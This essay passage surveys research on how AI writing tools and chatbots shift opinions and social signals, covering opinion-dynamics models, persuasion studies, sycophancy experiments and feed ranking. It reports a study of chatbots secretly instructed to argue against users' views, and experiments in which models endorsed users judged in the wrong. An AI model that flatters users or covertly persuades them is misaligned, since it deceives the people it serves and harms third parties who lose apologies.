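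People also disagree about what counts as an improvement on contested topics. The models tested in *IssueBench* consistently wrote in favour of gender-inclusive language, on which Americans are divided. The paper suggests that such stances may come from training for widely shared aims, such as fairness and kindness, rather than from partisan intention. Even so, the same side benefits each time someone asks for a text without specifying a view.

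A change that most people would welcome in a single message can mislead someone who reads many messages changed in the same way. Suppose hundreds of tenants use AI to write to a council about damp in their homes, and each letter comes out clearer, more polite and a little less angry. Every tenant may be pleased with their letter, but the council may conclude from the milder tone that the repairs can wait.

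## Does a small push grow or fade as it passes between people?

The tenants' letters went one way, to a council that read them and made a decision, but in most conversations people both read and write. Someone who keeps reading slightly more favourable posts about gun control may become slightly more favourable herself, and an AI tool may then push her next post further in the same direction. But people also have their own reasons for what they believe and tend to return to those beliefs. Depending on which effect is stronger, a small directional bias could matter a great deal to a society or hardly at all.

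### An extra neighbour who never gives way

Tsirtsis and colleagues, who measured how AI shifts the opinions in people's posts, also built a mathematical model of what happens next. They extended one that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. Each person holds an opinion between 0 (against) and 1 (in favour) and updates it in rounds. The new opinion is a weighted average of the one she started with and the ones she hears from the people she follows:

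$$x_i(t+1) = \lambda\, x_i(0) + (1-\lambda)\sum_j W_{ij}\, f(x_j(t)).$$

Here $x_i(t)$ is person $i$'s opinion in round $t$, and $W_{ij}$ is the share of her attention she gives to person $j$. The weight $\lambda$ on her starting opinion is her stubbornness. The function $f$ represents the AI's effect on how other people perceive $j$'s opinion. If $j$'s real opinion is $x$, they perceive it as $f(x)$. This covers both a tool that rewrites $j$'s post and one that explains it to readers. Without AI, $f(x) = x$ and the model is Friedkin and Johnsen's.

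The simplest rule for the AI is

$$f(x) = mx + (1-m)\nu.$$

The neutral point $\nu$ is the only opinion the AI passes on unchanged. The AI moves every other opinion towards $\nu$, leaving a fraction $m$ of the original distance, where $m$ is between 0 and 1. With $m = 0.9$ and $\nu = 0.8$, a post that expresses an opinion of 0.5 reads as 0.53.

Putting this rule into the first equation gives

$$x_i(t+1) = \lambda\, x_i(0) + (1-\lambda)\,m\sum_j W_{ij}\, x_j(t) + (1-\lambda)(1-m)\,\nu.$$

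The last term has the same effect as adding one friend who always holds the opinion $\nu$ and whom everybody listens to a little, so Tsirtsis and colleagues call the AI an "invisible neighbor." With $\lambda = 0.3$ and $m = 0.9$, this neighbor has a weight of only $0.7 \times 0.1 = 7\%$ in each update, but it influences everyone in every round and its opinion never changes.

### The condition for growth

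The one-off bias is the average shift that the AI makes in a single pass, before people influence one another. It equals $(1-m)(\nu - \bar{x}_0)$, where $\bar{x}_0$ is the average starting opinion. If $\bar{x}_0 = 0.5$, $m = 0.9$ and $\nu = 0.8$, the one-off bias is $0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.03$.

To find where the average ends up, Tsirtsis and colleagues assume that every message passes through the AI, that everyone is equally stubborn, and that each person receives as much attention in total as she gives. Friends who influence each other equally would meet the last condition. The average opinion that people hear, before the AI alters it, then equals the average of the whole population, so the shape of the network no longer matters. The average $\bar{x}$ settles at the point where another round would leave it unchanged:

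$$\bar{x} = \lambda\,\bar{x}_0 + (1-\lambda)\big[m\bar{x} + (1-m)\nu\big].$$

Without AI the average would have stayed at $\bar{x}_0$. Solving for $\bar{x}$ and subtracting $\bar{x}_0$ gives the total shift:

$$\bar{x} - \bar{x}_0 = \frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda + (1-\lambda)(1-m)} \times \text{one-off bias}.$$

The fraction is the amplification factor. It is greater than 1, so that the push grows, whenever $m(1-\lambda) > \lambda$. Two populations that differ only in stubbornness can fall on opposite sides of this line:

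| | $\lambda = 0.3$ | $\lambda = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| One-off bias | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| Shift after one round | 0.021 | 0.012 |
| Shift after two rounds | 0.034 | 0.016 |
| Amplification factor | 1.89 | 0.63 |
| Final shift | 0.057 | 0.019 |

In the less stubborn population, 63% of each round's shift carries over into the next, and the AI adds another 0.021 each round. In the more stubborn population, only 36% carries over. With $m = 0.9$, a small push grows if stubbornness is below about 0.47 and fades if it is higher.

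However much the push grows, the average can never pass $\nu$, so a population with no stubbornness at all would stop at 0.8. In the more stubborn population the push shrinks, but the average still stays 0.019 away from its old value for as long as the AI is in use.

The model also implies that the shift is reversible. If the tool disappeared, people would drift back towards their starting opinions, and at $\lambda = 0.3$ about 17% of the shift would remain after five rounds. Hacker and colleagues list possible irreversibility among their criteria for systemic risk, and nothing in this model would meet that criterion.

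### Simulations on a real network

Tsirtsis and colleagues then relaxed several of these assumptions. They simulated how opinions would spread across part of Twitter's follower network, with 81,306 users and about 1.8 million connections. They replaced the straight-line rule with curves they had estimated from a Gemma model's edits to real posts. A randomly chosen share of users put every post through the AI, and the rest wrote unaided. Users differed slightly in how stubborn they were. Each simulation ran for 100 rounds.

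The average opinion on abortion began slightly against it and became more favourable as more people used the tool. When 60% of users had the tool, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. Shifts were largest when people were not stubborn and the two sides were almost equal in size, with the AI favouring the smaller one. Results were similar on Facebook and Google Plus networks.

The amplification factor of 8.9 is the top of a range, and it probably depends on people being very easily influenced. In the simple formula, the factor can't exceed $(1-\lambda)/\lambda$, so reaching 8.9 would require a stubbornness $\lambda$ of about 0.1 or less, meaning that people give their own starting view at most about a tenth of the weight. The estimated curves may behave differently, but such people would be unusually easy to sway on a subject like abortion. Even a large multiple of a tiny bias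 can be a small change.

The simulations combine a real network and real AI edits with simulated people. Users of the tool accept every edit, and readers take every post at face value. Nobody argues back, discounts a post that sounds like AI or unfollows its author, although participants in Huq and colleagues' experiment often changed groups. The simulated users also start with randomly assigned opinions, whereas people on real networks often follow those who agree with them. A round could represent a day or a year, so the simulations don't show how soon a shift would appear.

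Some evidence supports the idea that people average what they hear with what they already thought. Researchers have tested Friedkin and Johnsen's model on human subjects and real data, including discussions in book clubs and the negotiations over the 2015 Paris climate agreement. But book club members and negotiators have to deal with one another, while someone scrolling through a feed can ignore almost everything in it.

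The straight-line rule pulls everybody towards the same point, so it also cannot represent a tool that makes both sides sound more extreme, as in Röttger and colleagues' study.

### When AI also learns from what people say

The AI in this model never changes, but developers train new models on text that people publish, and earlier models wrote or altered some of that text. Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, study what this loop could do to errors. They track how far beliefs are from the truth, rather than where opinions lie on a contested question. If $E_t$ is the average error in society and $Q_t$ is the error in the AI's output, then

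$$E_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\big[\alpha(1-\mu)E_t + \mu(1-\kappa)Q_t\big],$$

$$Q_{t+1} = \gamma Q_t + (1-\gamma)E_t.$$

The letters have these meanings:

- $\mu$ is the share of people's information that comes from AI.
- $\alpha$ is how much the network multiplies an error through repetition, resharing and ranking.
- $\delta$ is the share of errors that people correct or forget in each round.
- $\kappa$ is the share of the AI's error that a filter removes before anyone sees it.
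- $\gamma$ is the weight that each new version of the AI gives to older data, with the rest going to what society currently says.

Errors die out if

$$(1-\delta)\big[\alpha(1-\mu) + \mu(1-\kappa)\big] < 1$$

and grow without limit if the left side is greater than 1. The left side is the share of an error that survives one round when society and the AI both hold it. The retraining weight $\gamma$ does not appear. Provided there is some retraining, its intensity affects how fast errors grow or die out but not which of the two happens.

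Bos and Bosi conclude that the more a society relies on AI, the more strictly regulators must filter its output, even if errors would have died out without AI. Their own condition does not support this. If $\alpha = 1.1$ and $\delta = 0.2$, 88% of an error survives each round without AI, and 80% would survive if people got all their information from unfiltered AI. Any mixture falls between the two. Errors can grow only if $\alpha(1-\delta)$ is greater than 1, which means that people were already spreading errors faster than they corrected them before AI arrived. In that case, more AI would help. With $\alpha = 1.5$ and the same $\delta$, errors grow by 20% a round without AI but shrink by 4% a round if AI supplies 60% of people's information.

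This odd result arises because the AI in the full model makes no new mistakes. It only repeats society's old ones, and it does so without the multiplying effect of the network. A simpler version in the same paper is more informative. There the AI does not retrain but adds the same error $Q$ in every round, and society's error settles at

$$E = \frac{(1-\delta)\,\mu\,(1-\kappa)\,Q}{1-\alpha(1-\delta)(1-\mu)},$$

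provided that $\alpha(1-\delta)(1-\mu)$ is below 1. With $\alpha = 1.1$, $\delta = 0.2$, $\mu = 0.5$ and no filter, society permanently carries about 71% of the AI's error. A filter that removed half of the AI's error would halve that. So there is a case for filtering, but the reason is a lasting error rather than a collapse.

The paper also describes how AI could make a stable society unstable. Bos and Bosi assume that people check facts less when AI content is more common or less accurate, because checking becomes harder or less rewarding. In an example where AI supplies 30% of information, again with $\alpha = 1.1$ and no filter, about 86% of an error survives if people correct or forget 20% of errors in each round. If they remove only 5%, about 102% survives, and errors grow. The effect on checking is plausible, but the paper assumes it and does not measure it.

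Bos and Bosi also find that errors fade more slowly when people mostly talk to others like themselves, but this does not change whether the errors eventually fade. If a few platforms or accounts have most of the influence, focusing filtering on them reduces errors more than spreading the same effort evenly.

### Neutral AI in like-minded groups

An AI system can shift a group's opinion even if it takes no side. In the model by Tsirtsis and colleagues, the direction of a person's shift depends on the gap between the AI's neutral point, $\nu$, and what her neighbours say. If everyone in a group holds an opinion of 0.9 and $\nu$ is 0.5, the AI moves every message towards 0.5. If the group's opinions average 0.5, the same AI does not change the average.

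Grisold and Schneider (2026), in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, found a pattern like this in a simulation of 50,000 group discussions, in which language models played all the people. The simulated people rated 50 controversial statements, such as that parents should have the right to genetically modify their unborn children, on a five-point scale. In each round they exchanged ratings and short explanations with another group member and, in most versions, with an AI. They remembered their last four exchanges. Some groups had four very similar members, and others had seven with more varied backgrounds.

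An AI instructed to be neutral changed the average final rating by 0.123 points in the similar groups and 0.069 in the mixed ones, compared with discussions without AI. Grisold and Schneider suggest that like-minded people push each other away from the middle, and that a neutral participant interrupts this. Mixed groups already hear other views. The largest effects came from an AI that was given the person's background and instructed to agree or disagree. In mixed groups, an AI that disagreed moved ratings by 0.211 points with a profile of the person, but by only 0.123 without one.

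These results are a source of hypotheses, as Grisold and Schneider present them, not evidence about people. Language models that imitate humans tend to flatten the differences between them. The study also measured only the size of each change, not its direction, so it can't confirm that the neutral AI made groups more moderate. Part of each figure may be due to chance, because ratings differ between runs of a simulation and the measure counts every difference as positive. The two kinds of group differed in size as well as in similarity.

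Grisold and Schneider mention that regulators could try to check extremism by requiring companies to instruct their models to be neutral, but they acknowledge that this might reduce the diversity of views. It would also give a lot of influence to whoever decides what counts as neutral. And a one-sided group, such as campaigners against a new road, may be right.

### How long changed opinions last

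In Friedkin and Johnsen's model, what happens to a small push depends on how strongly people return to their earlier views. Experiments on persuasion give some idea of how strongly they do. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 40% of the persuasive effect remained after a month.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran a longer follow-up in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which compared AI with ordinary people, champion debaters and professional canvassers. Five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 participants rated their opinions again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to detect. In a separate experiment, AI had persuaded people to give 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity,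 but about four and a half months later it had no detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

Most of the change fades, but perhaps not all of it. If an effect that dropped to 40% in one month kept shrinking at the same rate, practically nothing would remain after ten months, but about 14% remained. The two studies used different AI models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a small part of a new opinion can become part of what a person believes. Friedkin and Johnsen's model can't represent this, because its starting opinions never change. If starting opinions can change, repeated pushes might add up to more than the formula predicts, and removing the AI would not fully undo their effect.

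*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) is better evidence that a chatbot's effect on people lasted two weeks than that it grew. About 50 people discussed moral questions with a chatbot that tried to change their judgments. An index of how far they had moved in its direction rose from 0.087 immediately afterwards to 0.158 two weeks later. But the index also rose after conversations with a neutral chatbot, from −0.020 to 0.030, so the gap between the two conditions grew only from 0.107 to 0.128. The two-week result was barely significant after the researchers had removed two outliers.

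The most direct test of whether small pushes build up is a field experiment with 3,160 people, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers gave participants a general-purpose chatbot for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they instructed some of the chatbots to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while one openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the covert effect was increasing.

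Much of the reason was that the chatbot had few opportunities to persuade. It raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw the topic mentioned. But this doesn't fully explain the result, because participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings later had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, yet were no more persuaded.

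Fading may be part of the explanation. The effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people who had a chance for such a conversation in the day before the final survey, and 0.059 among those who had one in the last week. Velez and colleagues caution that these groups were not random. In a side experiment in which they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it, an effect of 0.168 fell to 0.101 within three weeks.

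These findings count against the idea that brief, occasional pushes simply accumulate in a person's mind. They are less informative about tools that rewrite messages. A chatbot can push only when somebody brings up the economy, but a writing tool acts whenever its user asks for help with a message, including messages about politics. Its changes also reach other people, whereas the chatbot in this experiment interacted only with its own user.

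All of these experiments may also overstate how quickly a shared shift would fade, because they changed the opinions of scattered individuals, who then went back to friends and colleagues whose opinions had not moved. In Friedkin and Johnsen's model, a person in that position returns to her old view almost as soon as she hears from them. If everyone around her has shifted too, they no longer pull her all the way back, and at $\lambda = 0.3$ the shared shift shrinks by only 30% in each round. A push to a whole community could therefore last much longer than the same push to one of its members, even if its members are as stubborn as the people in the experiments.

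### What a field study would have to measure

Tsirtsis and colleagues call for a large study of users on a real platform. To find out whether a push grows, the study would have to assign the AI tool at random to whole communities, such as workplaces or online forums with few outside connections. Randomising individuals would not be enough, because people with and without the tool would influence one another.

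Researchers would need both the drafts people wrote and the versions they sent, since the difference between them gives the one-off bias. They would also have to survey people's opinions before the tool arrived, several times while it was in use, and for months after it was removed. The push grew if the average opinion in communities with the tool shifted, relative to communities without it, by more than the one-off bias.

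Such a study is feasible. On a 100-point scale, the two populations in the worked example would end up 5.7 and 1.9 points from where they began. Suppose community averages typically vary by 5 points for unrelated reasons. With 50 communities in each group, the standard error of the difference would be $5\sqrt{1/50 + 1/50} = 1$ point, which is small enough to tell growth from shrinkage. The harder part would be getting a company to share its users' drafts and switch a feature off for some users.

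The dataset *Talk2AI* (2026) contains conversations in which people discussed the same subject, such as climate change, with an AI model over four weeks. It could help show whether the effect of repeated exposure builds up within one person, but not whether that effect passes to anyone else.

LinkedIn withdrew its post-improvement tool, which may provide a natural experiment. If the tool had shifted opinions, and if Friedkin and Johnsen's model is right, the posts people write unaided should slowly drift back. But everyone may have lost the tool at about the same time, which would leave no obvious comparison group, and many former users can paste their drafts into a chatbot instead.

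## Does the harm reach people who do not use the system?

One person's use of an AI system can affect people who do not use it. These effects, called spillovers, include shifts in opinion that pass from person to person, but some involve no change of opinion. If writing tools and chatbots had no spillovers, a society could let each adult decide whether to use them, as it does with most software. Smuha's argument that the people who bear the wider harm never agreed to it depends on spillovers being real.

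There is fairly good evidence that AI makes some messages less informative, but much weaker evidence that people now have to use AI because everyone else does.

### What a polished apology is worth

A man who writes his own apology can get less credit for it because other people use AI, even if his reader is perfectly reasonable. Suppose 1,000 people apologise and half of them are sincere. Before AI, a well-worded apology takes effort, and 60% of the sincere people write one, compared with 20% of the insincere. Of the 400 polished apologies, 300 are sincere, so the probability that a polished apology is sincere is

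$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.75.$$

Then a free tool makes polishing easy, and the polished share rises to 90% of sincere apologies and 80% of insincere ones. Now 450 of the 850 polished apologies are sincere, so the probability that a polished apology is sincere falls to about 0.53. Readers can't tell who had help, so the lower figure also applies to people who wrote every word themselves.

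| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that a polished apology is sincere | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Probability that an unpolished apology is sincere | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Average credit that sincere people get | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Average credit that insincere people get | 0.42 | 0.49 |

On average, readers in this example still give an apology a 50% chance of being sincere, which is correct. But they can now barely tell sincere apologies from insincere ones, because the gap between the average chances they give the two groups has shrunk from 0.17 to 0.02. A survey of how much people trust apologies would not detect this change.

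Sincere people who could not find the words gain if they use the tool, because the probability that a reader assigns to their sincerity rises from 0.33 to 0.53. Sincere people who would have taken the trouble anyway lose. The result also depends on who takes up the tool. If AI had raised the share of sincere people who send polished messages to 90% and left the share of insincere people at 20%, polish would have become a better sign of sincerity, with a probability of 0.82.

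Job applications provide the best evidence of this from a real market. Freelancer.com gave some of its workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that workers with access matched their letters more closely to the job posts. Earlier research by Galdin and Silbert had found that such tailoring predicted who got hired. After the tool arrived, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%. The drop was immediate, and larger among experienced employers.

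Employers turned to workers' histories on the platform instead of their letters. That probably protected employers from many bad hires, but it puts a newcomer with no history at a disadvantage, even one who wrote a careful letter without help. Cui and colleagues studied hiring, though, where employers read many letters from strangers and soon notice when letters stop being a useful signal. Someone who gets two apologies a year has less chance to notice such a change, and usually knows the sender.

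### Labels, suspicion and readers who suspect nothing

The evidence on apologies comes from invented scenarios. Khadpe and colleagues scored messages as evidence of warmth, with 0.5 meaning no evidence either way. A note about AI's help lowered an apology's score from 0.75 to 0.50, removing all the evidence of warmth. A message of blame rose from 0.39 to 0.50 with the note, but only about 30 people read each version, and the change could have been due to chance.

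When asked why the sender had used AI, most readers guessed that he needed help finding the words or that the subject was sensitive. Khadpe and colleagues identified 145 reasons in the answers, and only nine were about poor character. But the note lowered his competence rating from 4.70 to 4.09 on a seven-point scale.

These findings seem to conflict with experiments in which readers did not know AI had been used. In Röttger and colleagues' study, such readers gave slightly more money to writers who had used it. Hohenstein and colleagues had found both effects in a 2023 study of text conversations with suggested replies, *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*. People felt closer to partners who used the suggestions and found them more cooperative, but thought less of partners they suspected of using the suggestions.

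The apology example can explain both. Readers who never think about AI still give every polished apology the old trust level of 0.75. Since 85% of apologies are now polished, readers' average trust rises to 0.69, although only half of the senders are sincere. The people Joos and colleagues tested were in roughly this position, since they assumed a human author when they were unsure. A label corrects the mistake for one message, because the reader learns that its polish took little effort, while general suspicion corrects it for all messages, including those that people wrote without AI.

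While readers are unsuspecting, the harm falls on them because they believe too many insincere people. As readers learn to be wary, the harm shifts to sincere people who write without help.

Reliable labels would protect people who do not use the system, since an unlabelled polished apology would again be worth 0.75. But senders have a reason to leave off a label that lowers the value of their message. Saying that one wrote something unaided may not be enough either. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), participants gave up some of their own money to punish people who had used a language model, and punished heavier use more. They punished people who reported low use more harshly than people whose low use they could see for themselves.

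That experiment is the most direct evidence that suspicion reaches people who hardly use AI, though it involved work on a task and not personal messages. Interviews give weaker support. In *Social Media Clones*, Liu, Shirvani and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 social media users about ideas for AI "clones" that would post and reply on a person's behalf, and found that clones could make an online community more sceptical. But the ideas were speculative, so the interviews can't show how people would behave if clones became common.

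People can also switch to signals that are harder to fake, as the employers did. Khadpe and colleagues suggest that a handwritten note may gain value because nobody can automate it, and that a stuttered apology may repair a friendship better than an eloquent one. They also fear that everyone will have to keep expressing more warmth to have the same effect. A visit or a phone call would restore much of the lost information, but it would take up the time that the tool was supposed to save.

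### The other person in the quarrel

When someone asks a chatbot about a quarrel, the other person isn't there to give their side. A sycophantic reply may then leave that person without an apology. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) begins by measuring how common such replies are. Across 11 models, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that every one of these writers was in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases on average.

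Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested the effect on users. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute from the forum, as the person readers had judged to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. The table gives the difference between the sycophantic and disapproving versions, on scales from 1 to 7.

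| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with the reply attributed to AI or a person | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live conversation | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Repair meant apologising, taking the initiative to improve things or changing one's own behaviour. Participants also wrote to the other person, and 75% of those who had received disapproving advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic advice. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may partly explain the difference. Telling people that a reply came from AI made them trust it less but did not reduce its effect on them.

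Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies as better and said they were more likely to return for similar advice. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little commercial reason to remove the flattery. The flattery also harms someone who is not the customer, the person who misses out on an apology.

The experiments don't show how much of the gap comes from flattery and how much from criticism, because no group received neutral advice. The researchers had tried neutral replies and found that people often took them as approval. They measured what users intended to do, not how the other person was affected. In the real conflicts, nobody knew who was at fault, and some people are better off when they stop apologising. The models included GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced, and flattery can change from one version to the next, as it did in a 2025 update to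 ChatGPT.

The harm to the absent party also depends on whom the AI replaces. Cheng and colleagues compared AI with Reddit users and professional advice columnists, who are strangers to the person asking. Friends may be much less strict, which is why several of Wan and Hwang's interviewees preferred a chatbot. The absent party may lose little if AI replaces a loyal friend, but loses more if it replaces an aunt who says "go and apologise".

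Withheld apologies would become a collective harm if people, including those who had never asked a chatbot for advice, came to expect fewer apologies and so offered fewer. The experiments did not test for this, but they do support the narrower claim that one person's use of a chatbot can leave another person worse off, and that the second person would have no way of knowing why.

### From the chatbot into speech

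Users may also carry an AI system's language habits into conversations where no AI is present. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined more than 30,000 papers and 1,000 presentations from machine-learning conferences in an early study, *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*. Words typical of language models, such as "significant", had become more common in both the talks and the abstracts. But conference speakers often read from notes, which AI may have helped to write.

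*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) examined 824,634 podcast episodes that software had classified as unscripted conversation. The researchers estimated how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT by combining data on other words that ChatGPT does not favour and whose use had followed a similar trend before its release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology episodes than this estimate predicted (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). The rise was about 30% in education and business podcasts, and sports podcasts showed no rise.

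The trend then reversed. By early 2026, use of "delve" was 15% below the estimate in science and technology, and 35% below it in a sample of all kinds of podcast. Yakura and colleagues think people began to avoid the word once it was known as a sign of AI, and newer models also use it less. Words less widely known as signs of AI, such as "meticulous" and "showcase", have stayed more common than expected.

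An experiment with 496 people supports the idea that users pick up such words directly. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot told to use one of two synonyms, for example "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other word 23% of the time. Only 15 people noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

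None of this establishes that the words reached people who don't use AI, because nobody knows which podcast speakers had used ChatGPT. Yakura and colleagues illustrate that spread only with a simulation, in which one well-connected source that never changes its word influences people who have no contact with it. A user who picks up "meticulous" from a chatbot could plausibly pass it on to a colleague, since the effect in the experiment was about as large as the one researchers have found when people talk to each other.

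A new word does little damage in itself. It is useful to researchers mainly as an indicator, since opinions and ways of reasoning might spread the same way but are harder to count. The backlash against such words may do more harm. Yakura and colleagues warn that listeners may come to associate words like "delve" with low skill or uncritical use of AI. Someone who has always said "delve" would then lose credibility even if she had never used AI.

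### The cost of staying out

Some products harm people who decline to use them. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes a trap in which people feel pressure to use a product because others do, although they would prefer that it did not exist. The study tested for this trap with more than 1,000 American college students, using real money to give them a reason to answer honestly. For instance, students named the payment they would need to give up an app for four weeks, and some later received a random offer that took effect only if it met that amount.

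| Average for current users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment they would need to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment they would need if other students were also asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for all participants on campus, including themselves, to quit | $24 | $6 |

TikTok is worth $55 to its average user by the usual measure, which compares using the app with being the only person who does not. If a user would also pay $24 for everyone to stop, then being left out while others carry on must cost her roughly $24 + $55 = $79, compared with being on a campus where nobody has the app. As a rough check, the Becker Friedman Institute's *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* reports that students without accounts would pay $67 for others to leave TikTok.

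Fear of missing out was the most common reason people gave for staying on an app they wished did not exist. It was the main reason for 76% of such users on Instagram and 40% on TikTok. Only 5% of students would have preferred a world without Maps, which people can use regardless of who else does. College students may feel this fear more than older people, and some of the researchers have founded a company that organises collective breaks from social media. Still, the results are strong evidence that a popular product can leave its average user worse off.

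The closest test for AI tools concerns homework. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, asked nearly 2,000 parents of teenagers how much they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription for their child. In the main experiment, the amount rose by more than 60% when the share of other teenagers using AI went from 20% to 80%. Parents who read that AI might weaken their child's quantitative reasoning became more pessimistic about its effects, but would pay just as much. However, 57% of them would have preferred a general ban on students using AI, compared with 44% of the other parents.

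This has the main features of a trap. The pressure to join grows with the number of users, and many people who give in to it would rather nobody had the tool. But the parents answered a yes-or-no question about a world without AI, with no money at stake, and fewer than half of them wanted that world when they were not given the warning. Bursztyn and colleagues did not measure how much the parents would pay for every student to stop, so the study doesn't establish that AI leaves the average family worse off. It also did not examine communication directly, and evidence of a trap there is still missing.

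The apology example suggests how sincere people could be trapped into using a tool that leaves them worse off as a group. With AI available, a sincere person who would otherwise send an unpolished apology raises her credit from 0.33 to 0.53 by using it. Yet the average credit for sincere people is 0.51 with AI available, down from 0.58 before. Insincere people gain, so a vote to abolish the tool might well be evenly split.

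*Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) uses a mathematical model to describe another possible trap. Each person gains in the short term by handing a task to AI, but training later AI models on the resulting text makes them less accurate and less varied. The argument is theoretical, and the severity of the harm depends on how much AI-generated text is used in training.

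People who don't use the system are not always harmed by it, and they can benefit. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people played bargaining games in which some could let an AI agent negotiate for them. The gains of players without AI rose by 21.6%, because the agents made proposals that were better for everyone. Similarly, someone who doesn't use AI benefits when a colleague uses it to write them a clearer email.

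An employer could find out which effect is larger for writing tools by repeating the social media experiment with its staff. It would ask them how much they would need to be paid to give up the tool for a month while their colleagues kept it, and then how much they would need to be paid, or would be willing to pay, for the whole office to give it up. If most people wanted payment in the first case but would pay in the second, the tool would be a trap, meaning that people use it but would prefer that nobody in the office had it.

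Leaving the system would then require people to act together, which is difficult even with a law. Australia has banned social media accounts for children under 16, but only about one in four 14- and 15-year-olds complied, according to a May 2026 research brief from the Becker Friedman Institute. About two-thirds would have to comply before young teenagers thought complying was worthwhile.

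## What do experiments on social media feeds show about society?

AI writing tools and chatbots are too new for anyone to have observed a society using them for ten years. Large platforms, however, have used recommender systems to rank posts for a decade or more, and researchers have changed the feeds of thousands of people to study the effects. Most of these experiments measure the effect on a person whose feed changes while everyone else's stays the same.

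### How a feed scores a post

When someone opens an app, the recommender system collects posts it could show and predicts how likely that user is to react to each one in various ways. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k\,p_k.$$

Here $p_k$ is the predicted probability of reaction $k$, such as a like or a comment, and $w_k$ is the weight the company gives that reaction. Posts with higher scores appear nearer the top. The code that X, formerly Twitter, released in 2026 predicts 15 reactions, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. Several of these reactions, including blocking the author, have negative weights, which push a post down.

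Suppose a user's feed has room at the top for either a friend's photo of her garden or an attack on a politician. These are invented figures, with a like worth 1 point:

| | Garden photo | Political attack |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a like | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Probability of a comment | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Score if a comment is worth 5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Score if a comment is worth 30 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

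The attack ranks above the photo only if a comment is worth more than 7.5 points. The formula doesn't refer to politics. The probabilities differ from user to user, but a company can apply the same weights to everybody, so changing one weight can reorder hundreds of millions of feeds overnight. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm* notes that platforms adjust their weights frequently.

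### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the feed would encourage people to interact with friends and family instead of passively watching videos. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, used internal documents to report that Facebook then gave posts 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment or reshare. Zuckerberg said the aim was to improve users' well-being. The documents also show that comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and that staff feared people would eventually leave.

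Giving weight to comments and reshares worked for Facebook as a business decision. People spent less time on the site, as the company had predicted, but the fall in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users also found posts from close friends more meaningful. But Facebook's own researchers concluded that the harm outweighed these benefits, because the change rewarded outrage. Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform."

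Political parties made similar complaints. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had moved its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Some European parties told Facebook that they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform. If so, the change also affected voters who had never used Facebook, because they were choosing between the same parties.

The documents record what parties and publishers told Facebook, and both had reasons to blame it. BuzzFeed's traffic, for example, had fallen 13% in the first half of 2018. There was also no comparison group. For instance, insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose 43% in 15 months, but that period began with the clashes over Catalan separatism. A Facebook spokesman replied that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media existed. The complaints are more convincing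 together than separately, because Facebook's researchers heard them from parties in Poland, Spain, Taiwan and India, whose politics have little in common.

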